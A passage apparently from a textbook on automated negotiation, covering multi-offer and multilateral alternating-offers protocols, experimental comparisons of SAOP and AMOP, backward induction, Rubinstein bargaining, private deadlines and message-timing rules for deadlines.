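Some protocols allow more than one offer to be open at a time. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (Sánchez-Anguix, Valero and colleagues, 2016) uses one taken from earlier work by Lai and colleagues. On each turn an agent may send up to k different offers, and the other agent may accept any one of them, leave, or send up to k offers of its own. Only the latest batch is open, so a counter-proposal closes the whole batch it answers.

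In their example with k = 3, agent A sends three offers and agent B replies with three others. A accepts none of these and sends two more, and B accepts one of those. B's acceptance has to name the offer it refers to. The bare "accept" of the 1998 negotiation thread would be ambiguous here. De Jonge's records repeat the offer, so they would work unchanged.

Batches are useless when price is the only issue. A seller who asks $9,500, $9,400 and $9,300 at once has in effect asked $9,300. Batches help when an agent is indifferent between several bundles. With the weights used earlier, and assuming the cinema they both like, Ana gets 0.7 from the compromise film at her favourite time and also 0.7 from her favourite film at Ben's favourite time. Ben gets 0.3 from the first bundle and 0.8 from the second, but Ana doesn't know which he prefers. If she can send only one, she may pick the wrong one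 and Ben may refuse it. If she can send both, Ben can pick the second and she still gets 0.7. The strategy of Lai and colleagues uses this by sending offers that are all worth the same to the sender, choosing those most similar to the other side's last offers.

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues wanted a protocol for a trade fair where visitors' phones negotiate over Bluetooth with the stalls they pass. Larger batches of offers can reduce the number of messages and speed up agreement, and they give the other side more evidence about the sender's preferences. A batch also makes reproposing easier, because an agent can include one of the other side's old offers and still suggest something new in the same turn.

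### Offers that nobody can make twice

In a protocol by the economist Nejat Anbarci, a refused offer can never be accepted later. Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024) analysed it for two parties choosing from a fixed list of outcomes, in *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*. The parties take turns, and neither may propose an outcome that either has already proposed. With m outcomes there can be at most m proposals, and if the parties refuse all the others, the last remaining outcome becomes the agreement. The protocol assumes that both parties prefer any agreement to none. It needs only each party's ranking of the outcomes, not utilities.

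Every refusal removes an outcome, so each party can rule out some of its worst outcomes. With six outcomes, the second party receives the first, third and fifth proposals and can refuse all three, so it never has to accept any of its three worst. The opening party receives the second, fourth and sixth but cannot refuse the last, so it can avoid only its two worst. Neither party needs to know the other's ranking to do this.

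When the parties do know each other's rankings, this often settles the result. Call the outcomes 1 to 6, and suppose that the two parties rank them as follows, best first:

| | Ranking | Can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Opening party | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Second party | 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 | 6, 4, 5 |

Only outcome 3 is left. Hazon and colleagues give a pair of strategies that leads there and forms a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The opening party begins with outcome 5, its own second choice and the second party's worst. The second party refuses and proposes 1, the opening party's worst. They continue in this way through 4, 2 and 6 until 3 remains. Proposing what the other side likes least uses up an outcome the proposer could never have obtained and leaves the better prospects on the list, though it would be odd in ordinary bargaining.

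A small change in the rankings can change the result substantially. If the second party preferred 6 to 2, outcome 2 would be among the outcomes that both parties could avoid. The opening party would then propose 2 first, the second party would refuse it, and the remaining play would end in outcome 6, the opening party's favourite. The refusal removes an outcome that neither party wants and leaves the second party with one fewer refusal to use on the others.

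The strategies also take little computation. The number of steps needed to find them grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, whereas searching every possible line of play would take twice as many steps with each added outcome.

Hazon and colleagues then had 150 people use the protocol in ten negotiations, against each other or against a program that followed the equilibrium. The people often departed from the equilibrium strategies but still tended to reach the equilibrium outcome. The program did significantly better than the people, although equilibrium programs had done badly against people in several earlier studies. The short list of options and the known rankings probably helped. A stubborn opponent can do little to upset the program's calculation when each refusal removes an option for both sides.

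### Three or more agents

With two agents, one acceptance makes a deal because the proposer already agrees, but with three it leaves one agent out. The Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol (SAOP) keeps the latest-offer rule but defines an agreement as a proposal followed by acceptances from all the other agents in turn (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017, *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*). Suppose a third friend, Carla, joins Ana and Ben, and X, Y and Z are offers, each a combination of film, cinema and time.

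| Move | Agent | Action | Who agrees to the latest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | proposes X | Ana |
| 2 | Ben | proposes Y | Ben |
| 3 | Carla | accepts Y | Ben and Carla |
| 4 | Ana | accepts Y | all three |

Carla's acceptance at move 3 does not end the history. Ana could have proposed Z at move 4 instead of accepting, which would have voided Carla's acceptance. Ben and Carla would then both have had to accept Z to make a deal. *Evaluating Multiparty Multilateral Turn-Taking Negotiation Protocols* (Festen, 2018) explicitly states that a counter-offer voids every acceptance given so far.

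With more than two agents, two of the six conditions for a legal history need rewording. An acceptance must repeat the latest proposal, which may be several moves back if other agents have accepted it since. No move may follow n − 1 consecutive acceptances, where n is the number of agents. When n is 2, both conditions are the same as the original ones.

The latest-offer rule is also harder on agents when there are more of them. Ben closed X at move 2, before Carla had a turn. If she liked X best, she could revive it only by proposing it again, and Ben could then refuse it. Festen also notes that the first agent has the initiative, while the last has more information because it has seen the others move. He accepted these biases to keep the protocol simple.

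### Voting on several offers

The Alternating Multiple Offers Protocol (AMOP) removes the problem by keeping every offer open until all the agents have voted on it. Aydoğan and colleagues divide the negotiation into cycles. In each cycle, every agent proposes one offer, and the agents then vote to accept or reject the offers one at a time. If everyone accepts an offer, the negotiation ends. If no offer gets unanimous support, all of them close and a new cycle begins.

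Festen renamed the protocol the Alternating Multi-offer Consensus Protocol (AMCP) and gave an example that fits the three friends. Ana proposes X, Ben proposes Y and Carla proposes Z. Ana and Ben vote for X, but Carla rejects it. Ben and Carla vote for Y, but Ana rejects it. All three vote for Z, which becomes the agreement. This takes twelve moves (three proposals and nine votes), while the shortest agreement in SAOP takes three moves.

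Carla can vote on X here, and everyone learns which offers each of the others would accept. The order of the votes still matters, because the first offer with unanimous support wins even if everyone would have preferred a later one. Festen also pointed out that the agents vote in turn and see each other's votes, so later voters know more than earlier ones. He would have preferred something closer to sealed votes.

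### Two tests with opposite results

Aydoğan and colleagues compared the protocols on the Genius platform. Under each protocol, three copies of an agent called Conceder negotiated with a deadline of three minutes. The agent's target utility starts at 1 and falls by the square root of the share of time that has passed, so it reaches 0.5 after 45 seconds. The agent proposes any offer whose utility is within 0.05 of the target. The researchers used five cooperative and five competitive scenarios, each with between 216 and 2,304 possible offers. They ran each scenario ten times in each of the six possible seating orders, for a total of 600 negotiations per protocol.

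SAOP did better than AMOP in every scenario. The three agents' utilities summed to about 2.35 on average under SAOP and 2.17 under AMOP, out of a maximum of 3. The gap was wider in the cooperative scenarios (about 0.23) than in the competitive ones (0.13). SAOP also did better on the product of the three utilities, which falls sharply when one agent does badly.

The researchers attribute the result to the time that voting takes. In three minutes the agents completed about 15,000 cycles of SAOP but only 3,000 of AMOP, and made between 22,500 and 45,000 offers under SAOP but 9,000 under AMOP. Because the agents lowered their targets as time passed, they tried fewer offers at each target under AMOP. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the result depends on the speed of the software and on using an agent that concedes from the first second. The researchers wanted to repeat the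 test with a limit on rounds instead of time, which would separate the effect of the time spent voting from the benefit of seeing all the offers.

Festen, a co-author of that chapter, used stronger agents in his thesis. He adapted to AMCP the three agents that scored highest on individual utility in the 2015 ANAC competition, Atlas3, ParsAgent and RandomDance. They negotiated over a railway scenario with eight issues and 655,360 possible offers, where the value of one choice depends on the others. Any of the three agents could fill each of the three seats, which gives 27 line-ups, and he ran each line-up 37 times, for 999 negotiations per protocol. The deadline was again three minutes, and every agent scored zero if they failed to agree. Every negotiation ended in agreement.

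He measured how far each agreement fell short of a benchmark agreement in three respects, so a lower number is better.

| Shortfall in | SAOP | AMCP | Difference between the averages | Average paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the utilities | 0.1179 | 0.1154 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 |
| Sum of the utilities | 0.2177 | 0.2117 | 0.0060 | 0.0030 |
| Lowest of the three utilities | 0.2052 | 0.2034 | 0.0018 | 0.0025 |

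AMCP did better on all three, and Festen concluded that the agents "prefer" it, meaning that they scored higher with it, since no agent could choose the protocol. He had expected SAOP to do better on the sum.

The differences are statistically significant in Festen's tests but tiny. Aydoğan and colleagues found a gap of 0.18 in the sum of utilities in favour of SAOP, thirty times Festen's gap in favour of AMCP. Festen's last two columns are also inconsistent. If both use the same 999 pairs, the average paired difference should equal the difference between the averages. His formula ignores the sign of each difference, which could make the paired figure larger but never smaller, yet in the middle row it is half the difference between the averages. It is safest to read his result as a draw.

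A draw is still informative because AMCP was much slower. Festen counted 43 offers per second under AMCP and 141 under SAOP. The agents also needed fewer offers to agree under AMCP, with a median of 48 against 125, and he inferred that they made better offers when they could see everybody's votes. His counts are hard to reconcile, however, because 141 offers per second over the average 150 seconds would be about 21,000 offers, and he reports an average of 2,006. The agents were also written for SAOP, so they made little use of the extra information that voting provides.

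The difference in agents probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Conceder lowers its demands continuously from the start, so it misses good agreements when cycles are slower. The competition agents settled after about 150 of their 180 seconds under either protocol, which suggests that they held out until late and had time to spare for voting. Neither study shows which protocol is better when agents are designed for the protocol they use.

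### Withdrawing offers and keeping votes

In the protocols described so far, agents cannot retract an offer before the others have answered it. Aydoğan and colleagues describe one in which they can, the Unstructured Communication Protocol of de Jonge and Carles Sierra. Any agent may propose an offer and retract it at any time. An agent accepts an offer by proposing the same one, and there is a deal once every agent has proposed the same offer and none has retracted it. If the seller and the buyer of the car both propose $9,000, they have a deal, whereas under alternating offers one of them would still have to accept.

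Negotiating without fixed turns is closer to how people talk, but it is harder to program. An agent that receives no message cannot tell whether the others are thinking, waiting for it to move, or gone, whereas people in a room can see each other's faces. Aydoğan and colleagues therefore preferred fixed turns for negotiations between programs alone.

*MOPaC* (Murukannaiah, Jonker and Pasman, 2021) makes it harder for agents to back out of their votes. It extends AMOP to cases where some of the parties can agree without the rest, such as friends looking for flatmates. Each agent proposes an offer and votes on all the offers, and every vote in favour states the smallest and largest group the agent would join. Suppose four friends vote on a flat. Ana and Carla would each take it in a group of two or three, Ben would take it in a group of three or four, and Dan votes against. Ana and Ben cannot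 rent it as a pair because Ben wants a group of at least three, but Ana, Ben and Carla can rent it together.

Before the protocol settles on a group, the agents vote once more, knowing how the others voted. Dan may change his mind and accept, but Ana may not switch to a rejection or lower her minimum. Under the formal rules she could still raise her minimum to four, which would in effect withdraw her acceptance unless Dan joined. The software prevents this by requiring each agent to accept in the second vote at least everything it accepted in the first. A vote still counts if the agent that cast it leaves the negotiation.

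## Round limits and discounting: solving the game backwards

The round limit gives one of the two agents an advantage, depending on whether N, the number of moves allowed, is even or odd. This section ignores clocks and message delays, which the next section covers, and assumes that the agents take turns until one accepts or the N moves run out. A proposal on move N is void because the other agent has no move left in which to accept it, so the only useful thing an agent can do on move N is accept the offer on the table. The proposal on move N − 1 is therefore a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the agent making it is in the same position as the seller who named a single price for the car.

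An agent can plan its earlier moves by working out what would happen on the last move, taking that as given when working out the move before, and continuing back to the opening. Game theorists call this backward induction. It produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium because it finds a best choice at every point the negotiation could reach.

### Choosing where to eat

Suppose Alice and Bob want to have dinner together and must agree on the food. Each knows the other's utilities and the round limit, and Alice moves first.

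| Outcome | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1 | 5 |
| Italian | 4 | 4 |
| Mexican | 5 | 3 |
| No agreement | 3 | 2 |

Alice would rather eat alone than eat Chinese food. Bob prefers any of the three to eating alone.

With N = 2, Alice makes one proposal and Bob can only accept it or let the talks fail. She proposes Mexican, which gives her 5, and Bob accepts because it gives him 3 and failure would give him 2.

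With N = 3, Bob makes the last proposal that Alice can accept. He would like Chinese, but Alice would refuse it, so he proposes Italian, and she accepts because 4 is better than 3. If Alice opens with Mexican, Bob therefore turns it down, because he can get 4 by countering with Italian. If she opens with Italian, he accepts immediately. Either way, they eat Italian and she gets 4.

With N = 4, the last useful proposal is Alice's again, on move 3, and she would choose Mexican. On move 2, Bob could suggest Italian, but Alice would refuse because she can get 5 by waiting. Bob therefore can't do better than Mexican, and if Alice proposes it on move 1, he has no reason to refuse.

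The same steps work for any larger N. Alice makes the odd-numbered moves, so she makes proposal N − 1 when N is even, and they eat Mexican. When N is odd, Bob makes it and they eat Italian. The only exception is N = 1, where Alice's single proposal is void and both eat alone. Even with a limit of 1,000 moves, adding one more changes the dinner from Mexican to Italian.

In this example, backward induction determines what the agents agree on but not when. With N = 4, Bob gets 3 whether he accepts Mexican on move 2 or on move 4. If delay reduced his payoff even slightly, he would accept on move 2.

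The method also relies on the agents remembering where they are in the game. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) considers a game in which one party makes all the proposals, choosing between a greedy one that keeps three quarters of the gain and a fair one that splits it evenly. A responder with a perfect memory would accept either in the final period, since it would otherwise get nothing, so the proposer makes the greedy offer at the start and the responder accepts. The paper then makes the responder absentminded, which in game theory means unable to tell some moments of the game from others, and a deal may then come late.

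### Dividing a pie that shrinks

Alice and Bob cannot split dinner between Italian and Mexican, but agents bargaining over money can split the gain in any proportion. The loss from delay then determines the split. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie of size 1, which shrinks to a fraction δ of its size after each round, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. They can make up to N proposals, but only the first n = N − 1 can lead to a deal.

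Write s(n) for the share that the next proposer gets when n useful proposals remain.

- With one left, the proposer takes everything, so s(1) = 1.
- With two left, the responder can refuse and take the whole of a pie that has shrunk to δ. The proposer has to leave it δ now and keeps 1 − δ.
- With n left, the responder can refuse and become the proposer with n − 1 left, which is worth δ × s(n − 1) now. The proposer leaves exactly that much and keeps the rest, so s(n) = 1 − δ × s(n − 1).

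Applying the last rule repeatedly gives 1 − δ + δ² − δ³ and so on, with n terms. Fatima and colleagues write the opener's share as this alternating sum, which adds up to

s(n) = (1 − (−δ)^n) / (1 + δ).

The responder accepts the first proposal, so the pie never shrinks. The threat of shrinking alone determines the division. The table gives the shares when δ is 0.9.

| Round limit N | Useful proposals n | Opener's share | Other agent's share |
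|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.181 | 0.819 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.837 | 0.163 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.343 | 0.657 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.691 | 0.309 |
| 21 | 20 | 0.462 | 0.538 |
| 22 | 21 | 0.584 | 0.416 |

As in the restaurant example, the opener does well when N is even, but this advantage fades as the limit grows because the pie is much smaller by the time of the last proposal. With δ = 0.9, the opener's share is within 0.01 of its long-run value of 0.526 once there are 38 useful proposals. With δ = 0.99, that takes 390 proposals. Without discounting, the share keeps switching between 0 and 1 as the limit grows.

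An, Gatti and Lesser (2016), in *Alternating-offers bargaining in one-to-many and many-to-many settings*, do the same calculation directly in prices. Each agent has a reserve price, the worst price it would accept, and its discount factor applies to the difference between that and the agreed price. To find the price an agent should propose, they adjust the price calculated for the next round until the other agent would be equally happy with the adjusted price now or the original price a round later.

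In the car sale, the seller's reserve price is $7,000 and the buyer's is $11,000. Let δ be 0.9 for both and N be 4, as in History A. On move 3, the seller would ask $11,000, for a gain of $4,000. On move 2, the buyer would have to offer the seller 0.9 of that gain, or $3,600, so the price would be $10,600. The buyer would then gain $400, which is worth $360 one round earlier, so the seller can open at $10,640 and the buyer should accept. In History A the buyer got the car for $9,500. The rules allow that price, but it is not the equilibrium price. The equilibrium price is $7,400 with N = 3 and $7,724 with N = 5.

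An and colleagues also allow the buyer and seller to have different deadlines, counted in periods and known to both. After its own deadline an agent would rather leave than accept any price, so only the earlier deadline matters. The advantage goes to whichever agent makes the last proposal before it, even if that agent has the earlier deadline.

### Bargaining with no last round

Backward induction needs a last move to start from. Rubinstein's game has none, but as n grows the term (−δ)^n in the formula shrinks towards zero and the opener's share approaches 1 / (1 + δ). If the opener has discount factor δ1 and the other agent δ2, the limit is

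(1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2),

and Rubinstein proved that this is the only division a subgame-perfect equilibrium can give in the game without a last round. For δ1 = δ2 = 0.9 it is 0.1 / 0.19, or 0.526.

This division is an equilibrium. Suppose each agent always asks for 0.526 and accepts any offer of at least 0.474. A responder who refuses 0.474 gets 0.526 a round later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 now, so refusing gains nothing. A proposer who asks for more than 0.526 is refused and gets 0.474 a round later, which is worth about 0.426 now.

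Proving that no other equilibrium division exists is harder, and Rubinstein's own proof is difficult. In his notes, Eric Rasmusen (2001) cites an easier proof by John Sutton, which Rasmusen thinks first appeared in a 1984 article by Avner Shaked and Sutton. It shows that the best and worst an opener could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium are the same. With δ = 0.9 for both agents, the argument goes as follows.

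1. Nobody can get more than the whole pie. A responder that refuses becomes the next opener, and getting the whole pie a round later would be worth 0.9 to it now. It therefore accepts any offer above 0.9, and the opener is sure of at least 0.1.
2. The responder would be just as sure of at least 0.1 if it refused and became the opener. That is worth 0.09 now, so it never accepts less, and the opener cannot get more than 0.91. Delaying agreement would not help the opener, since there would be less to share.
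3. A responder that can get at most 0.91 by waiting, worth 0.819 now, accepts anything above 0.819. The opener is sure of at least 0.181.
4. By the reasoning of step 2, the opener cannot get more than 1 − 0.9 × 0.181, or about 0.837.

The bounds 0.1, 0.91, 0.181 and 0.837 are the shares in the table that the opener would get with a round limit. They close in on 0.526 from both sides, so no other share is possible. When the agents have different discount factors, the same steps give x = 1 − δ2 × y and y = 1 − δ1 × x, where x is the share the first agent gets when it opens and y is the share the second gets when it opens. Solving for x gives Rubinstein's formula.

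An agent gets more of the pie the more patient it is. If the opener's discount factor is 0.9 and the other agent's is 0.8, the opener gets 0.714 of the pie. If the factors are swapped, it gets 0.357. Going first is also an advantage, since equally patient agents would otherwise split the pie evenly, but the advantage shrinks as the rounds get shorter. With δ = 0.999 for both agents, which is plausible for programs exchanging offers quickly, the opener gets 0.50025.

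Rubinstein also solved a version in which the pie keeps its size but each agent pays a fixed cost for every round. The opener gets the whole pie if its cost is lower than the other agent's, and only an amount equal to the other agent's cost if its own is higher. Suppose a round costs the buyer of the car $20 and the seller, who opens, $10. The seller then gets the whole $4,000 gain, for a price of $11,000. If the seller's cost rises to $20 and the buyer's falls to $10, the seller gets $10 and the price is $7,010. This sensitivity to small changes in cost is a good reason to distrust this version as a guide to real bargaining. With proportional discounting, a small change in patience usually changes the division only slightly.

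### Coins and the smallest unit of money

The uniqueness argument assumes that a proposer can always offer a responder slightly more than it would get by waiting, but real money comes in units, such as cents. Van Damme, Selten and Winter showed in *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit* (1990) that if the pie can be divided in only finitely many ways and the time between offers is short enough, any division can be the result of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

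For example, suppose two agents are dividing ten indivisible coins, δ is 0.95 for both, and both expect an 8–2 split in the first agent's favour no matter who proposes. If the second agent offers only 7 coins, the first does better to refuse, because getting 8 coins a round later is worth 7.6 now. It would accept 7.7 coins, but the coins can't be divided. The second agent would likewise refuse 1 coin, because getting 2 coins a round later is worth 1.9 now. Neither agent can therefore push the other below its expected share, and the same reasoning supports every other division, from 10–0 to 0–10.

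An agent that expects a share of s coins next round can reasonably refuse s − 1 now if waiting a round costs it at most one coin, that is, if s × (1 − δ) is at most 1. In the car sale, the gain is 400,000 cents. With δ = 0.9, waiting a round for a gain of $1,000 costs $100, far more than one cent, so the indivisibility of the cent does not let agents defend an arbitrary price. Van Damme, Selten and Winter prove more generally that, at a fixed discount rate, all the equilibrium payoffs approach Rubinstein's as the smallest unit shrinks to zero.

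Rounds are much shorter when software does the bargaining. Suppose the gain from the sale shrinks by 10 percent a day and two programs make one proposal per second. Waiting one round to get the entire $4,000 then costs about half a cent. If prices are in whole cents, this is less than the smallest possible price change, so every price from $7,000 to $11,000 is an equilibrium. Rubinstein's formula predicts an almost even split, but the programs could also settle on any other price in this range that both expected. With a round limit known to both, the game could again be solved backwards.

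### Several issues and several partners

The earlier comparison of procedures showed that bundling all the issues is best for each party. Backward induction shows how an agent chooses the bundle. On each turn, the proposer must offer the other agent as much utility as that agent would get from its own proposal in the next round. Usually many bundles do this, and the proposer picks the one that keeps the most utility for itself.

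To find the proposer's best offer, Fatima and colleagues divide the proposer's weight for each issue by the other agent's weight for it, which gives the utility the proposer gives up for each unit the other agent gains. The proposer gives away the issue with the lowest ratio first, then the next lowest, until the other agent has enough, and it usually splits the last issue it reaches. Working out the opening proposal takes a number of steps proportional to the number of issues times the number of useful proposals, so it is quick even for long negotiations.

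In one example, the agents divide two pies, δ is 0.5, and they can make two useful proposals. The whole first pie is worth 1 to the opener and 2 to the other agent, and the whole second pie is worth 2 to the opener and 1 to the other agent. If the talks reached the second proposal, the other agent would take both pies at half size, for a utility of 1.5. The opener must therefore offer it 1.5 now, and does best by giving it three quarters of the first pie and keeping all of the second, for a utility of 2.25.

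The table compares this with settling each pie separately at the same time, and adds the results for three useful proposals.

| Useful proposals | Procedure | Opener's utility | Other agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Separate | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Bundle | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Separate | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Bundle | 2.44 | 1.125 |

With two proposals, the opener gets the entire gain from bundling. The other agent gets what it could have taken at the end, which is the same as with separate pies. With three, the other agent also gains, because it could refuse and put together the next bundle itself. "Best for each party" therefore means that neither agent loses by bundling, but one may gain nothing. The opening bundle is unique unless two issues have the same ratio, in which case the proposer may give away either one first.

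Settling the issues one after another is worse for a different reason. The agents agree on the first pie in the first period, the second pie in the second period, and so on, so the later pies shrink before the agents divide them.

Bargaining with several partners at once requires an extra move. If a buyer who wants one car proposes a price to three sellers and all accept, the buyer has bought three cars. An and colleagues add a "confirm" move, so that an acceptance takes effect only when the agent that made the offer confirms it. The buyer can then confirm one deal and leave the other two. They find that an agent's bargaining power increases with the number of partners it can trade with and decreases with the number of competitors, though the order of moves still matters.

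### Deadlines the other side does not know

So far both agents have known when the game ends. A seller who is moving abroad on Friday has good reason to keep that deadline private, as does a buyer who needs a car by Monday.

Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, analysed two agents dividing a gain, each with a private deadline. The agents can make and accept offers at any time, without taking turns. The paper uses sequential equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to games with private information by also requiring each agent's beliefs about the other to fit the moves it has seen. In the only equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent with that deadline concedes everything.

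The reason is that making an offer reveals weakness. If the seller proposes $9,000 on Wednesday, the buyer can infer that the seller may not have long to wait, and should hold out for a lower price. If the buyer accepts, the seller learns that the buyer was also in a hurry and that waiting would have brought more. Rational agents in this model can therefore never agree on a split in between. Sandholm and Vulkan found that in most cases the deadlines override discounting and risk aversion, so an impatient agent gets no less than a patient one with the same deadline.

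Larson and Sandholm (2002), in *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, found the same waiting among agents that take turns, even though the result seems to depend on the freedom to stay silent, which strict turn-taking appears to remove. In their example, two delivery companies could save mileage by pooling their orders and trucks. Finding good routes is computationally hard, so the companies keep improving their solutions while they bargain over how much one will pay the other. At each stage, each company spends one step of computing on its own routes, the other company's or the joint plan. One company then proposes a payment, and the other accepts or refuses. Neither can see what the other has computed, but each can draw conclusions from the other's proposals and refusals.

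In equilibrium, the companies keep computing and make no offers until the first deadline, when one makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Bargaining with counter-offers therefore reduces to the one-price game. The companies lose nothing by waiting because their plans only get better with time. They would lose by waiting if the surplus shrank over time and utilities were known.

An equilibrium is easier to find when only one side's deadline is private. In *Alternating-Offers Bargaining with One-Sided Uncertain Deadlines*, Gatti, Di Giunta and Marino (2008) study the case in which the buyer knows everything about the seller but the seller is unsure of the buyer's deadline. Earlier methods did not guarantee an equilibrium for every combination of values, partly because some cases have no equilibrium in which every agent always makes a definite choice. A buyer with an early deadline would like the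 seller to think it can wait. If such buyers always bluffed, the seller would learn nothing from a refusal, but if they never did, the seller would take a refusal as proof of a later deadline, and a buyer with an early one would gain by bluffing. An equilibrium may therefore require the agents to choose at random, with the right probabilities.

Gatti and colleagues found two rules for choosing moves. One prescribes a single action at each point in time, and the other prescribes probabilities over actions. At every point, exactly one of the rules produces an equilibrium move. The solver starts at the buyer's latest possible deadline and works back to the beginning, applying whichever rule fits. When utilities are linear, the number of steps is proportional to the number of issues times the length of the bargaining, and considering more possible deadlines for the buyer barely increases that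 number.

That efficiency does not carry over to other kinds of private information. *Non-cooperative bargaining with arbitrary one-sided uncertainty* (Ceppi, Gatti and Iuliano, 2013) gives a method that handles uncertainty about any of one agent's parameters, including several at once. It replaces the bargaining problem with a finite game, solves that game and translates the strategies back. The method is fast when that agent has two possible types, but with more types the problem becomes hard, and the method can solve only small cases exactly.

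### Does anybody know the round limit?

Two people haggling over a car need not agree beforehand on a number of moves. They may stop when they run out of time or patience, which gives them no fixed number of moves to count back from. The argument about even and odd N does not apply directly to such talks.

Even when the agents don't know N exactly, the advantage still goes to the one who will probably make the last useful proposal. Suppose Alice and Bob know they have at least nine moves and may have a tenth. On move 8, Bob proposes Italian. If Alice refuses and proposes Mexican on move 9, she gets 5 if there is a tenth move in which Bob can accept, and 3 if there is not. If the chance of a tenth move is 40 percent, refusing is worth 3.8 on average, so she accepts Italian. If the chance is 70 percent, refusing is worth 4.4, so she refuses, and Bob should propose Mexican on move 8 instead.

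Some platforms' software sets a limit that both sides know. Agents in the 2026 ANAC contest were told the number of rounds in advance. eBay's Best Offer feature, which lets a buyer propose a price below the listed one, caps the number of offers a buyer can make on an item. Suppose the cap were three offers for each side, with the buyer opening and the seller countering each time. The seller would then make the sixth and last useful proposal, and with δ = 0.9 the formula would give the buyer about 25 percent of the gain. If the seller could not counter the buyer's third offer, there would be five useful proposals and the buyer would get about 84 percent.

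This prediction is weaker for a sale on eBay. A buyer who has used up the offers can still pay the listed price, and the seller can still sell to somebody else, so each side loses much less than the whole gain if one exchange ends without a deal. The seller also does not know what the buyer would pay. Suppose the seller of the car makes the last proposal and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $10,000 or $11,000. Asking $11,000 brings a gain of $4,000 half the time, or $2,000 on average, while asking $10,000 brings a certain $3,000. The seller should ask $10,000, and a buyer who would have paid $11,000 keeps $1,000 without making the last proposal.

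A platform that sets a round limit can try to keep it from favouring one side, most simply by changing how it chooses the opener. If the software counts a round as one move by every agent, two agents always have an even N, so the opener always makes the last useful proposal. Drawing lots for who opens, or running each pairing twice with the roles swapped, gives both agents the same chance of this advantage. With two moves each, Alice and Bob would eat Mexican if she opened and Italian if he did, so a fair draw would be worth 4.5 to her and 3.5 to him on average, although each dinner would still favour the winner of the draw.

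If the talks end at random, no move is known in advance to be the last. Suppose that after every refused proposal the software ends the negotiation with a probability of 10 percent, and that failing to agree is worth nothing. A share of the pie one round later is then worth 0.9 of the same share now, because there is a 0.9 chance of still being able to get it. The game becomes Rubinstein's with δ = 0.9, and the opener gets 0.526 of the pie whether the talks happen to last an even or an odd number of moves. Lowering the probability to 1 percent reduces the opener's share to 0.5025 and allows about 100 proposals on average if the agents keep refusing. The extra proposals help agents who are negotiating over bundles without knowing each other's preferences, since they may need dozens of exchanges to find a good trade and a random ending can cut them off first.

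## Clock deadlines and messages in transit

Under a clock deadline, the number of moves depends on how fast the agents are. Suppose programs acting for Alice and Bob have one minute to choose a restaurant, and each move takes two seconds, including the message's travel time, so they can make 30 moves. If each move took a twentieth of a second longer, they could make only 29. They would then eat Italian instead of Mexican, because Bob would make the last useful proposal instead of Alice. But neither program can count back from the last move, because neither knows which move will be the last until the minute is nearly over.

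Computing an offer also uses up time. Under a round limit, a program can spend an hour on one proposal without losing a move. Under a shared one-minute clock, a program that spends 20 seconds looking for a better bundle leaves both sides with a third less time. The first ANAC contest avoided this by giving each agent its own three minutes, much as a chess clock does, so a slow agent used up only its own time.

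The two sides may also have different deadlines. Suppose the buyer of the car has to leave at minute 10 and the seller at minute 12. If both announce this, minute 10 becomes their shared deadline T, and the seller can't use the two extra minutes. If either deadline is private, they have no shared T, and an early offer can reveal that its sender is in a hurry, as the previous section explained.

### What each side sees

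An agent knows when it sent each of its own moves and when each of the other agent's moves arrived, so its observed history contains those times. Suppose two programs bargain on behalf of the seller and the buyer of the car, with a deadline of 60 seconds and no round limit. All times in the table are in seconds from the start.

| Move | Sent (true history) | Delay ε (true history) | Time the seller's program sees | Time the buyer's program sees |
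|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller proposes $10,000 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Buyer proposes $8,000 | 14.0 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 14.0 |
| Seller proposes $9,500 | 58.0 | 0.8 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| Buyer accepts $9,500 | 59.5 | 0.7 | 60.2 | 59.5 |

Both programs record the moves in the same order, because strict turn-taking allows only one message in transit at a time, but they record different times. The seller's program waited 5.1 seconds for the first reply and cannot determine how much of that the buyer's program spent computing. The buyer's program measured its own computing time as 3.4 seconds. If it reported this, the seller's program could calculate that the two messages spent a total of 1.7 seconds in transit, but not that the first took 0.6 seconds and the second 1.1.

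The programs could write the sending time into each message. If their clocks agreed and both reported the time truthfully, each program could calculate the delay of every message it received, but not of the last message it had sent, which is the delay that matters at the deadline.

### An acceptance that crosses the deadline

All four moves in the table are legal, because each agent moved after the previous message had arrived and nobody sent anything after 60.0. Whether the car is sold depends on whether the acceptance is timed by when it was sent or when it arrived. Under the rule in de Jonge's textbook, an acceptance must arrive before T. This one arrived at 60.2, so there is no agreement, even though the history is legal and ends in an acceptance.

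A protocol can add a referee, a third program that receives all messages and decides whether an acceptance came in time. Some texts call it a notary. The buyer's program may have a faster connection to the referee than to the seller's program. If the acceptance that left at 59.5 reaches the referee at 59.7, the buyer has bought the car.

The buyer's program sees the same history in both cases:

(seller, propose, $10,000, 10.6), (buyer, propose, $8,000, 14.0), (seller, propose, $9,500, 58.8), (buyer, accept, $9,500, 59.5).

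This list does not show whether there is a deal. If the program is also bargaining for a second car, it cannot determine whether to stop. A third possible rule counts the time of sending, which would remove the buyer's doubt but leave the seller's program waiting for a message that might not be on its way.

| What counts | Time | Agreement? | Who cannot tell at 60.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | 59.5 | Yes | Seller |
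| Arrival at the other agent | 60.2 | No | Buyer |
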